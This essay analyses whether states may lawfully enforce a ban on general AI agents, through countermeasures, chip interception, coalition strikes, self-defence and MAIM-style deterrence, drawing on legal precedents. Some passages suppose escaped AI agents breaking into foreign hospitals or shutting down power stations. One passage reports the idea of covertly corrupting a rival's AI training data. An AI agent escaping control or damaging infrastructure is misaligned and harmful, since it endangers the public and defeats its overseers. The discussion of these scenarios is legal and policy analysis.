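Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves goes further than refusing to deal. It interferes with property that is normally immune, so coalition members would have to justify it as a countermeasure. *Scenario 17*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, works through a similar case in which the victim of a cyberattack asks its allies to ban the individual hackers from travelling, freeze their assets and take countermeasures against the state responsible. The travel bans are easy to justify, but it is harder to settle whether allies that were not attacked may take countermeasures, since this would mean breaking their own obligations to the attacker.

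Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility lets a state that has suffered no injury call another to account for breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole, or one owed to a group of states to protect the group's collective interest. The uninjured state may demand that the breach stop, and Article 54 preserves whatever right it has to take "lawful measures" to back up that demand.

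The phrase "lawful measures" was a compromise. An earlier draft had allowed countermeasures, and *Collective Countermeasures in Response to Cyber Operations Under International Law* (Martynova, 2024) describes how governments disagreed about this in the UN General Assembly's legal committee. The Commission found that state practice was still "embryonic" and left the question to later developments. Article 54 therefore permits these states to take lawful measures without settling whether countermeasures are lawful.

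More recently, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, though Russia had not attacked any of them. The freeze looks like a collective countermeasure, but most of these governments did not call it one, which makes it weak evidence of a customary right to take such measures.

Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support one that was. *Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2020) quotes her argument that states should be able to respond together when diplomacy is not enough but force would be unlawful. Delerue (2025) reports in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that ten other states had since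 taken positions, and that they disagreed.

CCDCOE reports that Austria accepts such measures where a state has broken a duty to the international community as a whole, and that Canada sees too little state practice to conclude that the law permits them, though it accepts that an injured state may ask for help. France rejected them in 2019. Positions are still changing, and ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, notes that Slovenia published its view of the law in 2026 and that Estonia plans to revise its own.

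Scholars have changed their views too. In 2014 Michael Schmitt, a leading authority on the law of cyber operations, thought collective countermeasures were impermissible. In *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, Schmitt and Watts (2021) explain that he changed his view as the threats changed and after he had talked to policymakers in many countries. Chatham House, a British research institute, takes a middle position, that other states have no separate right to take countermeasures but may, within limits, help the injured state with its own. Under this view, a small country whose hospitals an escaped agent had disrupted could still use another country's specialists.

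A treaty banning agents might make most of this dispute irrelevant among its parties. Under Article 42 of the Commission's rules, some breaches injure every party because each party's restraint depends on that of all the others. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. An AI ban would probably qualify, since no government would give up general agents if its rivals could keep building them. Every party could then take countermeasures as an injured state, without relying on Article 54.

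A coalition may not take countermeasures against a non-party that merely builds an agent, because the non-party has breached no obligation to anyone. Doing so would itself be wrongful and would entitle the non-party to take countermeasures in return.

A non-party might still break another duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. A non-party that knew an agent on its territory was breaking into foreign hospitals, and did nothing, would arguably violate this rule. The hospitals' governments could then respond to the break-ins, but they would have to stop once the non-party dealt with the break-ins, even if it went on building agents.

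Countermeasures also may not involve force, so a coalition could not burn out the chips even of a party in breach.

### Intercepting chips

The best model for stopping forbidden goods in transit is the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003. It followed an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship flying no flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles under its cargo of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles and no law prohibited the sale, so the United States let the ship go.

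The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Eleven countries agreed on a statement of principles in September 2003, and more than 100 governments have since endorsed it, including Russia's but not China's or India's. They agree to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials, but only as far as their own laws and international law allow. The initiative gets governments to use their existing rights quickly and together, and creates no new right to search anyone.

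Boarding a ship on the high seas normally requires the flag state's consent, so the United States negotiated boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large ship registries. Under its 2004 agreement, Liberia has two hours to answer a US request to board one of its ships. If it does not reply, the United States may board.

The best-known interception was of the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. At the German government's request, the ship's German owner diverted it to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts, so nobody had to board it by force. Since Libya was already negotiating, it is hard to say how much the seizure contributed to its decision to disarm.

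A similar scheme for chips would operate mostly at airports. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the largest cluster that MIRI's drafts would leave undeclared would fit in a van. Such light, valuable goods usually travel by air, often through trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia. Customs officers there could hold a suspicious crate until the buyer had proved who would use it. The governments of these hubs would first have to make it an offence to transfer such chips without a licence, because the PSI's principles do not cover ordinary computer hardware.

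Interception would work best against smugglers who buy through front companies. It would not work against a non-party that made its own chips or carried chips on its own ships or state aircraft. It also could not stop anyone from sending a model's parameters through a cable or renting chips in a country that had not joined the scheme.

### Bombing without a mandate

Coalitions have also used force without clear Council authorization in Kosovo, Iraq and Syria, and they gave different legal reasons in each case. A coalition enforcing an AI ban could draw on all three cases, but none would fully justify its use of force.

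In 1998 Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes in Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The Security Council demanded that the violence stop, but it did not authorize force, and Russia would have vetoed any resolution that did. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, starting on 24 March 1999. Britain argued that states may use force, as an exceptional measure, when nothing else can prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium argued this more fully before the International Court of Justice, which lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on the argument. Supporters of the bombing also pointed out that the Council had voted twelve to three against a Russian demand to end it, and that the Council later set up a UN administration in Kosovo.

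However, the Charter contains no humanitarian exception, and defeating a motion to condemn an operation does not authorize it, as the Cuban quarantine showed. The Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected a right of humanitarian intervention in 2000. Even some of the NATO governments that intervened in Kosovo said it should not set a precedent, which suggests they did not want others to have the same right.

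The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by the judge Richard Goldstone and the former Swedish minister Carl Tham, judged the bombing "illegal but legitimate" in 2000. The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and nothing else could have stopped the killings and atrocities.

This is the most attractive precedent for people who think an AI project might kill everyone, because it suggests that most governments will tolerate an illegal act that prevents something much worse. But the commission was judging a response to abuses that journalists and refugees had already described. An AI coalition would be asking for the same tolerance based on a forecast that many governments do not share.

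The United States and Britain relied on an old authorization when they bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, after UN inspectors reported that it was not cooperating. They argued that resolution 678 of 1990 still authorized force, because the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authorization, on condition that Iraq disarm, and a serious breach revived it. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had given this argument some support in January 1993, when the two countries and France bombed Iraq and he said that they had a mandate under resolution 678.

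The objection is that the ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council. Resolution 687 left the Council to decide on any further steps, so individual members could not declare the ceasefire over. Russia and China took this view in 1998.

The American and British governments made the same argument in 2003, with more to support it. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The resolution also provided that the Council would meet to consider any further breach. The American and British governments thought such a meeting was enough, but France, Russia and China thought the Council also had to make a further decision. Before the vote, the American ambassador had told the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for the use of force.

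Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised the prime minister on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, but that Britain had a reasonable case for acting without one. Ten days later, after Britain and its allies had failed to get that resolution, he told Parliament without qualification that the authority to use force had revived. A Dutch inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. That is the better reading, even apart from the false intelligence on Iraq's weapons, because the Council would have had little reason to reserve a discussion for later if it had already authorized an invasion in November.

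An AI coalition could not argue today that an earlier Council authorization to use force had revived, because the Council has never authorized force over AI. Because of the Iraq war, Russia and China now check every draft resolution for wording that someone might later cite as authorization for force.

The 2018 strikes on Syria were much closer in purpose to enforcing an AI ban, because they aimed to enforce a prohibition on a technology, chemical weapons, by destroying research and storage sites. On 14 April, a week after a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired about a hundred missiles at a research centre in Damascus and two storage sites near Homs, completing the operation within hours.

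Only Britain gave a full legal argument. It set three conditions for humanitarian intervention:

- There must be convincing evidence, which the international community generally accepts, of extreme humanitarian distress that needs immediate relief.
- There must be no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
- The force must be necessary and proportionate to that aim, and strictly limited in time and scope.

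France emphasized that Syria had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention and resolution 2118. The American government's published legal opinion dealt with the president's constitutional powers, not the UN Charter.

The French argument is weak because neither text lets individual states punish a violation by force, and a 1970 UN declaration prohibits armed reprisals. The British argument rests on a humanitarian exception that most states reject. Russia proposed a resolution condemning the strikes, but only China and Bolivia joined it in voting in favour, with eight members against and four abstaining. The vote helped the coalition politically but did not change the law.

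A data centre is a target much like the research centre in Damascus, and a coalition could promise an equally short operation. But a preventive strike would fail Britain's first condition, because nobody would yet be in distress. If an agent had already shut down hospitals in several countries, the coalition might meet that condition. It would then have to show that bombing the data centre would help, even though copies of the agent might be running elsewhere.

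### The coalitions of 2026

Governments have formed several groups on AI since September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states developing alongside UN processes and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. None of the groups has publicly proposed sanctions or force against a state.

| Initiative | Governments | What it would do | Coercion against states |
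|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Set standards, verify compliance, convene states when models cross capability thresholds | None |
| Technology stability board, under discussion since September | Canada, in talks with G7 and G20 governments | Test models before release | None proposed |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries, along with nine companies | Share evaluations and incident reports; companies keep the means to shut down their own models | None |

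The first of these has the widest membership. The countries listed in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later the list had grown to 21 countries but did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

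This group could hurt a violator. The Netherlands can withhold ASML's machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips, and Germany can withhold the mirrors those machines use. This would be a bold step, because the companies that buy the machines also supply the American AI industry, and Washington could retaliate.

Britain, France, Japan, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to comply strictly with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. It has no procedure for dealing with a country whose authorities do not enforce those standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's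 Paris Call* (2026).

Canada's proposal is the most likely to produce a permanent body. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a body like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. That board cannot bind anyone and relies on its members to put its recommendations into their own law. On 3 December, the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still calling for governments to set up an AI board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

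If a coalition without a treaty later wanted enforcement, it could copy the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force also has no treaty, but it publishes a blacklist of countries with dangerously weak controls and asks governments to restrict their dealings with them. Banks around the world avoid the listed countries. An AI board could list countries that shelter forbidden agents, and each coalition member could then use its own law to deny them chips and cloud computing.

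## May one state act alone?

A state acting alone may use the same lawful measures as a member of a coalition, from refusing to sell chips to taking countermeasures. It would have to claim self-defence to bomb a data centre without the host government's consent or a Security Council decision. Both AI drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article XII.

### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) emphasizes that the state using force must justify it.

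In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify, but supplying rebels with weapons does not. The United States, however, maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful measure would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that the defender uses no more force than it needs. In 2005 the ICJ doubted that Uganda met these conditions when it captured airports and towns deep inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because Uganda said it was responding to raids near its border.

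Other states may help a victim of an armed attack, but under the Nicaragua judgment the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, and the ICJ rejected this partly because El Salvador's request came long after the American operations had begun. A state therefore could not lawfully bomb a laboratory on behalf of humanity.

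A forbidden training run takes place on the builder's own territory and damages nothing abroad. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering military and economic competition, but the precedent of nuclear weapons suggests the same answer for superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal can destroy a country, yet states have not generally treated building one as an armed attack on the countries within its range.

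### How early may a state strike?

The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and said it had met it.

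Lawyers still use Webster's words to distinguish anticipatory force, used against an attack about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later. Most governments consider preventive force unlawful, but they disagree about how close an attack must be before a state may use force.

On the strict view, which the wording of Article 51 supports, a state may not use force until an armed attack has at least begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, considers pre-emptive strikes unlawful unless the Security Council has authorized them. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* quotes the best-known reply, from the scholar Thomas Franck, who thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive.

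A looser view treats an attack as imminent if the defender has reached its last window of opportunity to prevent it, even if the attack itself is some way off. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, set out the most influential version. Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, lists several factors to weigh:

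- how immediate the threat is
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much damage it would do
- whether a later chance to stop it would harm fewer bystanders

Under Bethlehem's principles, the defender need not know exactly where or how the attack will come. Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by terrorist groups and, as Lawfare noted, acknowledged that they were controversial. Britain's attorney general endorsed the factors they list in 2017. Critics reply that the principles reflect the practice of the few states that strike terrorists abroad, while customary law depends on the practice of states generally.

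The Bush administration went furthest in its National Security Strategy of 2002, which argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, but it was a doctrine of preventive force. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who helped to draft such justifications for the US government, points out that the United States did not use preventive self-defence as its legal argument even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The doctrine is therefore poor evidence of what the law allows.

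| View | What the attacking state must show | Would a forbidden training run be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An armed attack has begun | No |
| *Caroline* | An attack is about to happen, and nothing else can stop it | No, unless someone is about to attack with the result |
| Last window | An attack is probable, and waiting would lose the last chance to stop it | Perhaps, if the builder plans an attack |
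| 2002 doctrine | A grave danger exists, even if its timing is unknown | Probably, but few governments accept the doctrine |

The last-window view suits AI fairly well, because a strike may work only before training ends. After that, the developer can copy the model to other sites within hours. But an attack must still be probable. If a government planned to use its new agents to disable another country's nuclear forces, that country might have a serious claim to act during training. It would have no such claim against a company building an office assistant, even if the treaty banned the assistant.

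### Accidents and very large harms

Many supporters of a ban fear an agent that its builder cannot control more than they fear a planned attack. Leys examines a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which choose and fire at targets without a specific human order. In its Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ distinguished sending fighters from supplying weapons, and it has been reluctant to treat damage from naval mines as an armed attack. Leys therefore thinks a country hit by another state's autonomous weapon might have no right of self-defence if no human commander had ordered the strike.

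In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the ICJ also asked whether Iran had aimed its missile and mines specifically at American ships. This suggests that intent matters, though the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. Harm from a civilian agent whose builder intended none is harder to call an armed attack than harm from a mine or an autonomous weapon.

However, a government that knows about an accident and refuses to stop it has chosen to let the damage continue. For example, an escaped agent might be shutting down power stations abroad while the government where it runs knows this and refuses to switch it off. If people were dying as they would in a bombing, the victim state would have a fair claim to self-defence. The agents' break-ins of 2026 were far less serious.

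The attacking state also bears the risk of being wrong. Leys explains that necessity is an objective test, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not make an attack lawful. A government that bombed a computing cluster and then found that the cluster had been training a permitted protein model would have broken the UN Charter.

The scale of the possible harm, which is among Bethlehem's factors, is a good reason to act earlier against an attack that is probably coming, but it cannot make up for the absence of one. Some advocates would argue that scale is enough, because even a one percent chance of human extinction is an enormous expected loss and a state that waits for proof may not survive to use it. But if scale were enough, any country in range of a rival's nuclear missiles could lawfully strike first today.

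The argument that a state may use force to ensure its survival has slightly more support. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence where a state's survival was at stake. But that passage concerned which weapons a defender may use, not whether a state must face an attack before using force. D'Alessandra reports that some scholars see a right of "self-preservation" gaining acceptance since the 2026 war with Iran, because other governments criticized the war so mildly. Mild criticism is weak evidence for a new exception to the ban on force, since governments may hold back for many reasons.

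### The plea of necessity

Necessity is also a separate defence for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest. Unlike a countermeasure, it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. A state might therefore invoke it when acting against a non-party, which has broken no treaty by building an agent.

The International Law Commission's 2001 rules set strict conditions for a plea of necessity. The state must face a "grave and imminent peril" and have no other way to avert it. Its action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. The state also must not have contributed to the situation.

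The Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in March 1967 and began to leak. After attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal argument beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. Bombing a data centre would differ because it would mean attacking another country's territory, while the ship was an abandoned wreck on the high seas.

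In 1997, the ICJ held that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, saying that it would damage the environment and water supplies, but the Court found these fears too uncertain. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, so a court would probably find that peril too uncertain as well. The Commission's commentary, however, allows some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril.

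A plea of necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory rule, so it cannot excuse aggression or, probably, any large air strike. It is more plausible as an excuse for freezing assets or sabotage that falls short of force. The United States and China would have trouble using it even for these measures, because their own companies did the most to create general agents. A state that succeeds with the plea may still have to pay compensation.

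### When the host state does not control the company

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defence in response to terrorism, although a private group had carried out the attacks. Many lawyers have since accepted that private groups can commit armed attacks. JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, cites 2005 principles from Chatham House that include the same point.

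Using force against an armed group inside a country that did not itself attack anyone is more controversial. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that the group has attacked may do so if the host country will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Only about a dozen governments have clearly endorsed the doctrine, Mexico and Brazil have objected to it, and the ICJ has never adopted it.

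A company that merely trains a forbidden agent has not attacked anyone, so the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would not apply. If its agent did cause damage comparable to an armed attack, the victim state should normally first ask the host government to act. Most governments that host a large data centre could cut off its electricity the same day, so few would be unable to act. A government might still be unwilling because it valued the company or did not believe the evidence.

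If an agent ran on rented servers in six countries, a state would have to decide separately for each country whether it may act there alone. One host country's refusal would not justify an attack on the other five.

### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence and said that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons. It also said it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then would have spread radioactive material over the city. This was an early example of a state arguing that it had to strike before its last chance passed, and it resembles the argument for striking before a developer can copy a model.

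The Security Council rejected Israel's claim that its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defence. Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on June 19, strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted in favour and, according to Just Security, took the view that the mere capacity to destroy another state does not justify defensive force. That principle would also rule out bombing a data centre simply because of what its models might be able to do.

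Many people judged Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor more kindly after 1991, when the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme became known. It is still unclear whether the raid set back Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret programme. Bombing an AI project might likewise push its successor into hidden or scattered sites.

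By contrast, when Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, the Security Council did nothing, and hardly any government besides North Korea's condemned the attack. However, Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel had made no legal claim for other states to accept, so their silence is weak evidence that they considered the attack lawful.

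Secrecy also limits the value of Stuxnet as a precedent. This malware wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but no government admitted to the operation, so none had to defend it. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed over whether it was an armed attack. Corn and Jensen note, however, that no state has called it a use of force.

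Corn and Jensen think most cyber sabotage is milder than Stuxnet and falls below the threshold of force. Their main example is secretly corrupting the data that a rival uses to train AI. They think international law does not bar such an operation unless it breaks the rule of non-intervention. A careful operation to spoil a training run would therefore be much easier to justify legally than an air strike.

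### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. According to D'Alessandra, both governments appeared to claim that this was a last window of opportunity to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Israel also considered itself already in an armed conflict with Iran, and so thought it needed no new justification. The United States claimed collective self-defence of Israel. The ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* explains that this claim is valid only if Israel's own claim is valid.

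Adil Haque, a law professor quoted in Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), found no Iranian armed attack on Israel that was under way or about to happen. On June 12 the IAEA found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, but such a breach is not an attack. A group of UN experts called the Israeli strikes "a blatant act of aggression", according to *The Unlawful Israeli-U.S. Attacks on Iran in 2025* (2026), an article in an Iranian journal. Russia and China condemned the strikes, while G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

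The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. Iran retaliated against American forces and against states that had taken no part, including Kuwait and Qatar. Nearly 2,000 people had died across the region by the end of March.

The United States justified the attack on several grounds in a letter to the Council on March 10. It claimed that the attack continued an existing armed conflict and that it was collective self-defence of Israel. It also called the threat imminent, arguing that imminence must take account of Iranian misconduct since 1979.

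Just Security rejects each of these claims. The 2025 fighting had ended in a ceasefire, and the fact that a war is under way does not establish that starting it was lawful. The letter identified no Iranian armed attack on Israel, and past wrongs do not amount to a new threat. The attack was also unnecessary, because Omani mediators expected technical talks to resume the following week.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, which he later retracted. He said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, so the United States struck first. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, quoted by D'Alessandra, replied that a state cannot claim self-defence against the response to an attack it is helping to carry out. It would first have to withdraw its help and try to talk its partner out of the attack.

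The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important factor in judging the 2025 strikes. They found Israel's case harder to make in 2026, because the earlier bombing had set the programme back. The attackers had used what they described as a last chance in June 2025, then attacked again eight months later, which weakens the last-window argument in general. AI developers finish new models every few months, so a rival could describe each training run as the last one it could stop.

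Defenders of the 2026 war relied more on morality. Sharon (2026) reports in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* that some experts think a dogmatic reading of the Charter fails in the face of tyranny. Their argument resembles the Kosovo commission's verdict of "illegal but legitimate", and it leaves the attack illegal.

The legal objections limited the help that other states gave. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted American use of bases on their territory to avoid complicity. D'Alessandra counts 22 countries that offered only to escort tankers after the fighting or to support defensive operations. A state that wanted to bomb a distant data centre might also need its allies' airfields and airspace, and their lawyers would raise the same legal questions.

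### The case for being ready to strike

The best-known call for force against AI projects is a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop large training runs worldwide, with no exception for their own militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

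Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or private violence. Yudkowsky answered that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that allies should carry out a conventional strike even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate, and should say so in advance. He also distinguished lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful force.

Under existing law, the strike Yudkowsky describes would be unlawful unless the UN Security Council authorized it or an attack was imminent. He concedes that most treaties bind only their members and that striking a state outside the treaty would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the Council unanimously condemned that raid. His better argument is that no rule about sovereignty is worth everyone's death. That argument's strength depends on how likely extinction is, and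 most governments have not accepted his estimate.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through AI. Because every power knows this, they argue, none would dare to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

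Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing. To keep sabotage from escalating into war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell one another about these steps, build data centres away from cities and allow more inspection. The paper says it does not advocate attacks, and presents deterrence as something states will tend towards anyway. By contrast, the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* called it "a call to action", although the strategy also covers chip security and domestic manufacturing.

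*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default, but adds that stability would require each side to see what the other was building and be able to disrupt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. That is plausible for an enormous training run, but much less so for general agents, which may involve no new training. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

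The law makes this strategy difficult in two ways. First, deterrence relies on threats, and the Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. Second, the sabotage that is easiest to defend legally is quiet and reversible, but a rival that blames a software bug for its failed training run has not been deterred. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to an arms race, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if developers protected their projects so well against hackers and spies that only missiles were left to threaten them with.

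### A right open to every state

In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General considered whether states should be free to use preventive force. The panel accepted force against an imminent attack but opposed letting states act alone any earlier, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It wanted states with a case for earlier action to bring it to the Security Council.

The United States might be the first country to suffer from such a right in the case of AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would reasonably see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it was finished, and hope to keep the war limited. Data centres have already become targets. An analysis in Just Security describes how Iran struck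 some in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence is supposed to work this way, because the United States would also have to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, so governments should try to make the situation stable. This is a reasonable prediction about great powers, but it offers little to a country that cannot see into foreign data centres or reach them. Such a country would be exposed to sabotage without being able to deter it.

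Yudkowsky wants force used only to support a rule that the enforcing states obey themselves, so he could also reply that letting other states enforce it would do no harm. That reply works only while everyone agrees on the facts. A government could falsely accuse a rival, or sincerely mistake a weather model for an agent, and without an independent body to settle the dispute, the accused would have to trust the accuser's judgment. Katzke and Futerman prefer to remove the motive for attacking. They think states would rather restrain themselves than race if they could verify that their rivals were also restraining themselves.

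A third answer is to let a state act alone only under certain conditions, such as a technical limit agreed in advance, published evidence and penalties if the state turns out to be wrong. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed a general scheme like this for preventive force. A government that accepted such conditions would lose much of the speed and secrecy that make acting alone attractive.

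## What if the violator or its protector holds a veto?

The governments best able to build a forbidden agent can also stop the Security Council from acting against them. American companies make the most capable AI systems, Chinese companies are their closest rivals, and both countries are permanent members of the Council. Their vetoes weaken the other routes too. A treaty body can only refer a case to the Council. A coalition or a single state that wants to bomb a data centre without the Council's permission has to meet the strict tests of self-defence.

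The great powers insisted on the veto in 1945, and the veto's defenders argued that any attempt to use the UN against one of those powers would start another world war. Similarly, even if the Council could lawfully order an attack on American or Chinese data centres to enforce an AI ban, carrying out the order might cause a nuclear war.

### Violators with and without protection

The veto matters least when no permanent member wants to protect the violator. The Soviet Union had a friendship treaty with Iraq, but it voted for the trade embargo that the Council imposed in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and it later voted to authorize force. Today, a country that no permanent member protects could run a powerful agent on imported chips, but it would struggle to develop one that rivals the American or Chinese systems. The Council is therefore most useful against the projects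 that other states could most easily stop without it, by refusing to sell chips.

A permanent member's veto makes it harder for the Security Council to act against that member's clients. Russia vetoed more than fifteen draft resolutions on Syria during its civil war, and the United States has vetoed dozens that criticized Israel. A protector may also own part of the AI infrastructure it is protecting. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, so a strike on the campus would destroy American property. But a protector's willingness to shield a client can change with relations among the great powers. China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, but in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions.

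When the violator is a permanent member, it can vote on its own case. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on peaceful settlement, so it does not cover sanctions or force. The other members cannot easily change this, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members. Expelling the violator needs a recommendation from the Council, which the violator could veto.

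### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to remove the veto for a dangerous technology came in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would have inspectors and would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. Violators would face swift punishment, and Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

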